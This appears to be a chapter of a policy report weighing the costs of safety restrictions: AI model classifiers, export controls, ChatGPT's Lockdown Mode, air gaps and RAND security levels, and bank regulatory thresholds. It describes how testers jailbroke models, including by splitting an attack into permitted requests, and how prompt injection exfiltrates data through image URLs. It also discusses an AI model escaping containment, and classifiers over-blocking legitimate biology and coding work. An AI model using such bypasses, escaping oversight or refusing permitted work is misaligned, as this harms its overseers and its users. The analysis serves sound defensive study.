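Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one.

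The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

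A developer can restrict specific users only as precisely as it can identify them. The order did not bar US citizens from using the model, but they lost access for 19 days along with everyone else. A developer that plans to restrict a model by nationality, profession or employer should have a working way to verify these before the restriction becomes necessary.

Anthropic described the bypass as minor. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive work inside the safety margin, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were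 extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a different one. The new classifier also produced more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. If the blocked behaviour really was harmless, programmers lost capability for very little direct protection. However, they gained access to the model, because the controls ended once the new classifier was in place.

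Anthropic then began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different kinds of attack the technique works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find the technique.

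Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Haiku 4.5 could do the same work. Without an agreed scale, a government that hears of a jailbreak may struggle to tell a small breach from one that unlocks everything, and restricting the whole model will seem safest to it.

### How Anthropic loosened the restrictions

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the list of allowed and forbidden content, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products.

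The benefit went mostly to students, clinicians and people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Fable 5 still barred dual-use work, which could serve either medicine or weapons and includes virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In the example above, the number of biology sessions with a fallback would drop from 190 to about 29, and most of those remaining would probably belong to researchers, who were no better off than before.

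Anthropic defended the original restriction by saying that waiting to release Fable until a more precise classifier was ready would have delayed access for all users by weeks or months. Instead, people with biology questions went without the model for about two months, and everyone else could use it except during the export controls. If biology makes up a small share of use, the total loss was much smaller than it would have been with a delay. Drug developers might disagree, since Anthropic also describes biology and medicine as the fields where AI can do the most good.

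The next change came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, yet expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This was possible because Anthropic also changed the classifiers to trigger less often on defensive tasks, such as repairing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 also lets everyone search for flaws in *source code*, the text that programmers write.

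The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that runs on a computer. A company that defends its own software has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. The rule will sometimes block a defender, such as a hospital that wants to check a device whose maker won't share the code. But it separates attackers from defenders better than a ban on the whole subject.

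News reports put the improvement at 60 percent but differ on what fell by that amount. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60 percent reduction in false positives. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean that the classifiers are more accurate, because some interventions are justified. If the classifiers used to interrupt 100 sessions and now interrupt 40, some of the 60 differences may be old mistakes that a better classifier avoids, and others may be searches of source code that Anthropic used to block on purpose and now allows.

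Anthropic also planned to reduce the loss of privacy with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it expected to introduce later in the year. According to ITPro, the system would keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

### Access for vetted users

Professionals whose work the classifiers still block can apply for trusted access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Its Cyber Verification Program offered security specialists Opus 5 in September, with Mythos 5.1 due to follow. OpenAI similarly reserves GPT-6 Astra's attack-building functions for approved defenders.

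Vetting bases part of the decision on the person rather than the request. A classifier cannot determine from a question about growing a virus whether the user works on vaccines, but checking the user's employer provides better evidence. Vetting can still fail if someone steals an approved account or if an approved employee has bad intentions. It also takes time and paperwork, which a large drug company can handle more easily than an independent researcher.

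In September Anthropic was also offering a third kind of access through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Every customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without getting direct access to Mythos. These customers get the scans and suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model to write an attack.

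Anthropic also released the next version in two forms. On 9 November it launched Fable 5.2, the public model, which kept strong cyber and biology safeguards, and offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply through the two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these programmes as recently expanded.

### What Anthropic published about missed requests

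A fall in blocked requests is an improvement only if the classifiers don't also miss more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic published a good deal of evidence about this for cybersecurity and much less for biology.

For the June launch, it built an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages per task and go back to an earlier point whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but did find two that worked on a single task. Participants could not go back after a block or automate their attacks through direct access to the model, so a determined attacker without those limits would have had an easier time.

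Britain's AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The tests were still under way when Anthropic released the model.

In September the classifiers for Fable 5.1 flagged essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test, and an updated automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. This suggests that Anthropic reduced false positives in cybersecurity without making the safeguards much easier to break. But a test that a classifier passes perfectly cannot detect small changes, and the examples came from Anthropic's own categories of harm.

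The testing company Trajectory Labs found a weakness that a more accurate classifier may not fix. Its testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1. In ten sessions they split an attack into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as repairing a flaw, testing the repair and writing a small utility, without showing Fable the target or stating the overall goal. They ended up with a working attack in four sessions, after a weaker model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results without help. If a future Fable contributed something that weaker models cannot, blocking individual requests would not be enough, and the developer would have to connect requests across conversations, which the 30-day storage rule makes possible.

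Anthropic wrote in August that it had verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It did not publish the share of such requests that the classifier missed before or after the change. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in 1,000 could produce the same 85 percent fall in fallbacks as one that misses one in 20. The public can therefore see how much capability Anthropic returned to users in August, but not how much protection it gave up, if any.

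### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which removes functions from ChatGPT for people who face an unusual risk of attack, such as executives and security staff. It is meant to protect them from *prompt injection*, the kind of hidden command that CaMeL guards against. ChatGPT may follow such a command and send private data from the conversation to an attacker.

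Such a theft needs a way in for the command and a way out for the data. Lockdown Mode mainly closes the ways out:

- ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests beyond OpenAI's own network.
- It doesn't display images from the web in its answers. An app that loads an image contacts the address where the image is stored, and a hidden command could put a stolen password into that address.
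- Agent mode and deep research, which browse and act over many steps, are off.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor cannot connect to the network.

The hidden command can still get in through an uploaded file or a stored web page, and it may make ChatGPT's summary wrong or misleading. Data can also leave through outside apps that an organisation has connected to ChatGPT and kept available. Because the mode protects the user and not the public, it does not stop anyone from misusing the model.

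OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode through its plans for businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and later extended it to personal accounts. An organisation's administrators assign the mode to members and decide which connected apps they can use, so a member who misses live browsing can't switch the mode off. This addresses the problem Hansen raised about KPTI, that the people who most need a safeguard are often those who most want to be rid of it. On a personal account, the owner decides whether to use the mode, and an attacker might try to persuade them to turn it off.

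### Apple's earlier version

The name and the idea come from Apple, which added a Lockdown Mode to the iPhone, iPad and Mac in 2022. Apple designed it for the few people, such as journalists and dissidents, whom governments might target with commercial spyware. Such spyware often gets onto devices through complicated features that process data from strangers.

Apple's mode therefore blocks link previews, most types of message attachments, and FaceTime calls from people the user hasn't called before. It also turns off a technique that speeds up JavaScript, so some websites load slowly or don't work properly. Users can exempt a website they trust, which restores some of its functions but reduces their protection.

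There is some evidence that Lockdown Mode works. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, described an attack by the Israeli company NSO Group and said it had never seen the attack succeed on a device with the mode on. But successful spyware may be harder to find, so this doesn't prove that the mode stops every attack.

Neither Apple nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people use its mode, so the benefit is hard to estimate. If one in ten of the people at serious risk turns on a mode that stops nine in ten attacks, the mode prevents about 9 percent of the attacks on the whole group.

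### Who loses capability and who can restore it

| Restriction | Who loses capability | Whether they can see it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's fallback | Mostly people who work in security, biology and chemistry | Yes, through a notice or an error message | Anthropic, which took about two months to narrow the biology classifier |
| Fable's original limit on AI development | People who build large AI models | No | Anthropic, which replaced it after two days |
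| Trusted access to Mythos | Everyone Anthropic has not approved | Yes | Anthropic, one user or organisation at a time |
| The June export controls | Every user, in practice | Yes | The US government, which took 18 days |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | The user it protects | Yes | An administrator or the account's owner |
| Apple's Lockdown Mode | The user it protects | Yes | The device's owner |

Users who turn on either Lockdown Mode lose some functions but get the protection themselves. They can judge whether the exchange is worthwhile, so it makes sense to let them choose. Fable's classifiers cannot be voluntary, because an attacker would switch them off. A toxicologist who loses access to the best model gets little personal benefit in return, and has good reason to complain or move to a competitor with looser rules.

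Anthropic can change a classifier without changing the model, which let it correct the overly broad biology restriction within weeks of resuming service. It could weaken a useful restriction just as quickly, and the only sign to users would be fewer notices. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure a classifier's miss rate without running thousands of dangerous requests. A change to Lockdown Mode would be easier to detect, because live browsing is either on or off and a user can test it in a minute.

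## Isolating the most critical systems: air gaps

An *air gap* goes further than Lockdown Mode, which closes only some of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. No cable or wireless link connects the protected system to another network, so data gets in or out only when somebody carries it. Operators accept this inconvenience where a remote attacker could do very large harm.

A *one-way link*, also called a data diode, takes away less capability than a full air gap. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can travel back. The right direction depends on the danger. Operators of a power station mainly want to prevent sabotage, so they point the link outwards. Office staff can then read the plant's temperatures and pressures but can't send it a command. A company that wants to prevent theft points the link inwards, so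 it can bring data in without letting its secrets out.

### What operators give up

With a full air gap, somebody has to check every file, copy it and carry it across. A one-way link removes the need to carry files by hand, but the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. Suppliers can't log in remotely to repair a fault, so an engineer has to travel to the site, and the system may be out of use in the meantime.

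Updates also reach isolated computers late, which weakens the protection. Suppose an air gap stops 99 percent of attacks, and attackers try a newly discovered flaw once a day. A company patches its connected computers after two days but its isolated ones only after 90. Two attempts reach an unpatched connected computer, and on average 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 attempts reach an unpatched isolated one. For that flaw, the gap cuts successful attacks by a little over half, not by 99 percent. The gap keeps its full benefit only against flaws that nobody can patch yet.

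### Nuclear plants and the power grid

The US cybersecurity rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, applies to the digital systems that a plant uses for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and to supporting systems whose failure could harm those functions. It doesn't cover most of the plant's office computers. The operator must provide high assurance that the covered systems are protected against cyberattacks.

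The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply, which is to arrange a plant's networks in levels from 0 to 4, with the safety and security systems at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back, and no computer on a lower level may open a connection to a higher one. The strictest isolation therefore covers a small part of the plant, and engineers can analyse its data on ordinary networks.

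North American grid standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact, but they don't require an air gap even for high-impact systems. The largest control centres are high impact. A power plant is generally medium impact if it can produce at least 1,500 megawatts, and most smaller plants are low impact. For high- and medium-impact systems, operators must set up a defended boundary and route remote users through an intermediate computer that checks who they are.

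The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), most of the grid's systems are in the low tier and face fewer requirements, but a coordinated attack on many of them could cause the kind of harm the higher tiers are meant to prevent.

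Suppose a regional grid keeps 2,000 megawatts of generation in reserve, so it can lose any one 300-megawatt plant without a blackout. If an attacker shuts down ten of these plants at once, the grid loses 3,000 megawatts and operators have to cut off customers. Each plant is correctly rated low on its own, but the ten together have twice the 1,500 megawatts that would put a single plant in the medium tier. If they all use the same remote-access product, one flaw in it could expose every plant. Rating AI deployments one at a time carries the same risk when thousands of minor deployments run the same model.

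NERC studied this danger in 2022 and then rewrote the standard for low-impact systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). FERC proposed to approve the new version in September 2025 and approved it in March 2026. The new version requires operators to verify the identity of remote users, protect passwords and other login data in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or from low-impact sites that outside networks can reach. An earlier change covered only remote access by suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023).

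Regulators raised the minimum requirements for the low tier instead of moving many small plants into the medium tier. This costs each site less and covers all the sites an attacker might target together. Two members of the public thought the requirements were still too weak. Tammer Haddad objected that operators would have to detect intruders but not respond to them, and Michael Ravnitzky wanted mandatory barriers between parts of a network, so that an intruder at a minor site couldn't move on to a critical one. FERC declined to add either requirement. It replied that operators of low-impact systems must already have plans for responding to incidents, and encouraged NERC to work on response times.

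FERC also relaxed an assumption about physical separation. The existing standards were based on the assumption that operators kept hardware and software on site, as FERC explained when it proposed the change in 2025. A companion rule from March 2026 makes it easier to use virtual machines, which reduce the hardware an operator needs. But when two systems share a processor, only software and the processor's own controls separate them, and Meltdown showed how those can fail.

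### Whether gaps stay closed

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a congressional hearing in May 2011, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011). Sean McGurk, who directed a cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that his department had made hundreds of assessments at private companies and had never found the network that ran the equipment separated from the business network. The assessors found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

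The companies were not a random sample. McGurk told the committee that the assessments were voluntary, and that his teams also went to companies that had already suffered an intrusion. Companies that ask for help may have worse security than others, or they may take it more seriously. McGurk also didn't say how many of the companies had believed their networks were separate.

A typical company may have had far fewer than 11 connections, since the average would be about 11 even if 24 companies had one each and the 25th had 250. More importantly, every company had at least one, which is all an attacker needs. Companies may have improved since 2011, but FERC's recent concern about remote access suggests that many industrial sites can still be reached from outside networks.

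Some things still have to cross even a complete air gap. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, spread partly on removable drives and damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no connection to the internet. At the hearing, Dean Turner of the security company Symantec called it the first publicly known threat aimed at industrial control systems.

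In 2021 another security company, ESET, reviewed 17 toolkits that attackers had built to get into air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, so strict control of removable media would have obstructed every one of them. However, the review could include only known attacks.

Despite these cases, an air gap can keep out almost everyone except the most capable states. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, according to the research organisation RAND (2024), at least four zero-day flaws. Few attackers have such resources. How much of the risk the gap removes depends on which attackers the operator expects.

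### RAND's five security levels

AI developers would isolate a model mainly to prevent the theft of its weights, whereas a power station's operators isolate it to block outside commands. Anyone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. RAND noted in its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

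RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five *security levels* (SL), each based on the attackers it should stop. These levels grade protection against theft and are unrelated to the safety integrity levels used in industry.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How the developer keeps the weights apart | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keeps sensitive data inside the company | Not specified |
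| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Stores weights only on servers, never on staff computers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Uses dedicated devices and lets staff reach the weights only through restricted software | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolates the storage and limits in hardware how fast data can leave | 4 |
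| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Puts the weights on a completely isolated network | 8 |

The last step, from SL4 to SL5, is large. In AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, attackers at SL4 have up to $10 million and about 100 people, while those at SL5 have up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. It also exempted models that serve customers from complete network isolation, since an isolated model can't answer requests over the internet.

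AI may have made the lower levels weaker than they were in 2024. RAND pointed out that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-day flaws is very different from defending against one with two, and it expected only capable states to have that many. GPT-6 Cyber can now find many such flaws too. If a criminal group obtained a similar model, a developer at SL3 would face an attacker with abilities RAND expected only from states, and would need some of the SL4 measures to get the protection SL3 was originally meant to provide.

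### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first set of requirements for the fifth level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose advisers include security staff from AI developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

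The draft divides a developer's computers into two nested zones. The outer zone is an air-gapped network, which may join several sites through encrypted links. Researchers work there, and AI models can run experiments without a person first reviewing all the code. The inner zone consists of *weight enclaves*, which hold the most dangerous models and only the systems that need direct access to their weights. Each enclave must fit in one building. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it, and every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before running there.

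Nobody may bring a wireless device into the protected rooms, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and visitors need an escort.

These zones apply tiers within a single company. Most research needs no direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules don't apply to most researchers. Customers would lose access to an isolated model altogether, because its network is not allowed any outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that earns more by using its best models for internal AI research than by serving customers with them. It could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres.

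An isolated network still has to take in data, as the one at Natanz did. The draft tells developers to hold all outside data in a separate area, scan it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and have people review what the scanners flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect such content if a sophisticated attacker made it.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

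A model in an enclave has to send its answers out, so a link that only carries data in would make it useless. The draft instead requires hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data. This works because the weights of a large model take up far more space than its answers.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 AI agents doing research. Each produces 50 tokens a second, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the agents need to send out 200,000 bytes a second. If the developer sets the limit there and the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief who used the entire allowance would need

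2,000,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 10,000,000 seconds,

or about 116 days. The security team would have that long to notice. With 10,000 agents and a limit ten times as high, the thief would need only 12 days. The capability loss is therefore a ceiling on how much work the isolated model can deliver.

Developers can raise that limit by sending out less data per task. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning makes up 90 percent of the text, the 1,000 agents would need only a tenth of the allowance, and stealing the weights would take more than three years. But a thief who compresses the weights to half their size would need only half that time, so the developer needs a safety margin.

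The limit works the same way if the thief is the model itself. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat. She doesn't think any design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she expects strong containment to delay its escape.

A rate limit does not protect secrets that fit in a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies five similar levels to the methods that make AI systems better. A person can reveal such a method in a short conversation, so developers have to divide the knowledge among their staff. At the top two levels, they may also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication.

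### What isolation would cost researchers

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows AI research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some thought developers could limit outgoing data without much effect on legitimate work, while others expected such limits to harm it severely. Some wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

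Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Under the later draft, weight enclaves at different sites must not connect directly, so developers who train one model across several data centres would have to carry large updates between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make such training infeasible, and list the problem as an open question.

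Even a moderate slowdown would matter to a company with close rivals. If isolation made research 20 percent slower, a developer would finish 9.6 months' worth of work in a year and fall back by 2.4 months, which is most of a three-month lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns in an essay that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

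IFP therefore proposes that the US government help build the capacity for SL5 first and leave the decision to use it for later. A full-scale facility would cost tens of billions of dollars, but merely having one wouldn't slow anyone's research. Secure buildings and special chips take years to design and build, so a developer that starts only when a test shows that a model is dangerous will be years too late. Anthropic, by contrast, could retrain and release a classifier within weeks.

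### What developers have in place

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. That month Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a measure RAND places at SL4. OpenAI's controls on Astra and Anthropic's pretraining delay were also partly meant to improve security. None of these measures is an air gap, and both companies still serve their main models over the internet.

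Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the document says that listing their names doesn't imply they endorse everything in it. Their contributions also don't show that either company meets the standard.

Outsiders have little evidence beyond the companies' own descriptions. No developer appears to have published an independent test of whether its weights could be stolen. Such a test is possible, and RAND's SL4 benchmark includes automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a role he has proposed for outsiders with access similar to an employee's. With permission, these evaluators could try to send a large dummy file out of the protected systems and publish how far it got.

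## How safety tiers have weakened in other industries

AI developers have used safety tiers for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether such tiers last. Banks, chemical plants and airlines have worked under tiered safety rules for decades, and in some of these industries the tiers have weakened. Lawmakers raised the threshold for the strict tier, firms stayed just below it, or safeguards lapsed at sites still in that tier.

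### The $50 billion line for American banks

After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the US Congress told the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). They also required *stress tests*, which estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis, and plans for closing the bank in an orderly way if it failed.

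A 2018 US law raised the asset threshold for stricter bank standards to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply those standards to banks with at least $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and put most banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion in the category with the lightest requirements.

Some increase was reasonable, because a threshold fixed in dollars covers more banks as prices rise. The Federal Reserve (2018) examined this effect in a note. But US consumer prices rose by only about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018, which would justify a threshold of about $58 billion. Even a threshold that grew with the whole economy would have stayed below $70 billion.

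Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018. It passed $100 billion in 2020 and $200 billion in 2021. Its regulators used a four-quarter average, so it entered the stricter tier only in June 2021, and some of that tier's rules had long transition periods. The Federal Reserve later compared the rules that applied to SVB with those it would have faced without the changes:

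| Requirement | Under the old rules | What applied to SVB |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test by the Fed | Every year from 2020 | First test due in 2024 |
| Stress test by the bank itself | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| Internal test of liquidity | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis | Full requirement | None; a reduced version due in late 2023 |
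| Subtracting paper losses on bonds available for sale from capital | Yes | Optional |
| Plan for closing the parent company | From July 2019 | None |

A separate threshold in the old system, $10 billion of foreign exposure, triggered the full liquidity requirement and the rule on paper losses. SVB crossed that threshold in 2020.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

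### Would the old rules have saved the bank?

The Fed calculated that in February 2023 SVB had only 83 percent of the liquid assets needed to meet the full liquidity requirement, a shortfall of about $14 billion. It would have passed the reduced version with 102 percent. Another $14 billion could not have stopped the run once it started, because it would have covered only a third of the first day's withdrawals and a tenth of the $142 billion that customers requested over two days.

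Earlier stress tests might not have revealed the problem either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, while SVB lost money because rates rose. The old rules could still have helped by forcing managers and examiners to look at the bank's weaknesses several years earlier.

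The Fed's own review, published in April 2023, listed SVB's managers and directors first among the causes of the bank's failure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, SVB failed its internal liquidity tests and changed its assumptions to make its risks look smaller. Supervisors underestimated the problems and then acted too slowly. The review also cited the looser rules and a policy change that made supervisors less assertive. It concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

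Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that the real failure at Silicon Valley Bank was supervision under existing rules. It cites a group of banking experts who said supervisors should not have needed stricter standards to catch such basic mismanagement. The Fed's examiners noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022.

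Davis Polk relies on a report by the Fed's inspector general, which attributes weaker supervision to the new rules only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. That period still mattered, because supervision did not keep pace with the bank's growth. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that examiners spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, while its assets rose from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion. Hours per billion dollars of assets fell by about 40 percent. The recommended 50 hours a year for checking SVB's liquidity came from a scheduling model designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

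The team for large banks did not start to fully staff its SVB unit until the bank formally crossed the threshold, partly because officials didn't want to seem to apply the stricter standards early. The threshold therefore determined both how closely examiners looked at the bank and which rules it had to follow. Davis Polk's argument is stronger for the period after June 2021. In 2022 examiners spent 24,719 hours on SVB, more than three times as many as in 2019, but did not downgrade its overall rating until August.

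The dispute continued in 2026. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a June letter to Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, arguing that the change in supervisory culture had mattered. In September, Bowman presented the preliminary findings of a review by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling concluded the looser rules did not cause the delays. Starling blamed a culture in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to make a mistake.

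Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history and clear the way for more deregulation. The Fed had not released the full report, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the preliminary findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence. Less than three weeks after Bowman's speech, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Fed planned to raise its thresholds again.

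### Staying just below a threshold

A size threshold is simple to apply and leaves firms little room to argue about which side they are on. But the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* warns that it can create a "cliff", where a small amount of growth brings a large increase in obligations. A bank near the threshold can avoid those obligations by growing more slowly or selling assets. If many banks do this, they cluster just below the threshold, which economists call *bunching*.

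The New York Fed (2016) looked for bunching just below $10 billion, another threshold in the 2010 law. Among all quarterly reports from banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, 48 percent were below $10 billion in the five years before the law and 77 percent in the five years after it, according to MReport. The researchers found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, so a general change in bank sizes is an unlikely explanation. Vincent Hui, a bank consultant, thought banks were probably delaying crossing the threshold to prepare for it, in which case some of the bunching is temporary.

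Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, used the size of such a cluster to estimate what regulation costs. They modelled how many banks of each size there would be without a threshold and compared this with the actual number. A bank will shrink only if that costs it less than the rules would, so a bigger cluster implies more expensive rules. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, the cluster was absent before 2010, and none appeared at other round numbers, such as $20 billion and $40 billion. The estimated cost for a bank with $50 billion was 0.52 percent of its average annual profit.

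*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) puts this cost at about $4 million a year, of which only $1 million came from the extra rules at $50 billion. Even a small cost can evidently change how firms behave near a threshold.

The $1 million figure can also be used to check roughly whether the rules at $50 billion were worth keeping. SVB had about four times the assets of a $50 billion bank, so a proportionate loss to the insurance fund from the smaller bank's failure would be about $4 billion. The extra rules would then pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of such a failure by more than one in 4,000. This estimate leaves out the costs to borrowers and supervisors, but also the harm that one bank's failure does to others.

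Siedlarek and Wang then examined what happened when the thresholds moved, using data from 2016 to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion decreased once the rules at that threshold disappeared, and the rate at which banks grew past it roughly doubled. A new cluster formed around $90 billion, below the new $100 billion threshold, and a weaker one formed below $250 billion. The clusters moved with the rules, which is strong evidence that the rules caused them. Siedlarek and Wang could not tell whether the new thresholds slowed growth overall, because only four banks crossed $100 billion before the change and five after it. Inflation and pandemic savings also made banks larger during those years.

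French employment law has a similar threshold at 50 employees, where firms took on extra duties, including setting up a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms just above 50 employees than the rest of the size distribution would predict. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Most of these rules had little to do with safety, so the study shows how firms respond to a threshold but not how much protection workers lost.

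Bunching just below a regulatory threshold doesn't always reduce safety. A bank that stays small to avoid the rules will also do less damage if it fails. Safety suffers when a firm can change the feature that regulators measure without reducing the danger, for example by splitting one hazardous operation between two companies.

### When safeguards lapse: Buncefield

A site can remain in the strict tier after its safeguards stop working. The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, was in the stricter of the two tiers under Britain's major-hazard regulations. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling one of its tanks with petrol. The tank had a gauge that showed control-room staff the fuel level, and a separate switch meant to stop the flow if the tank became too full.

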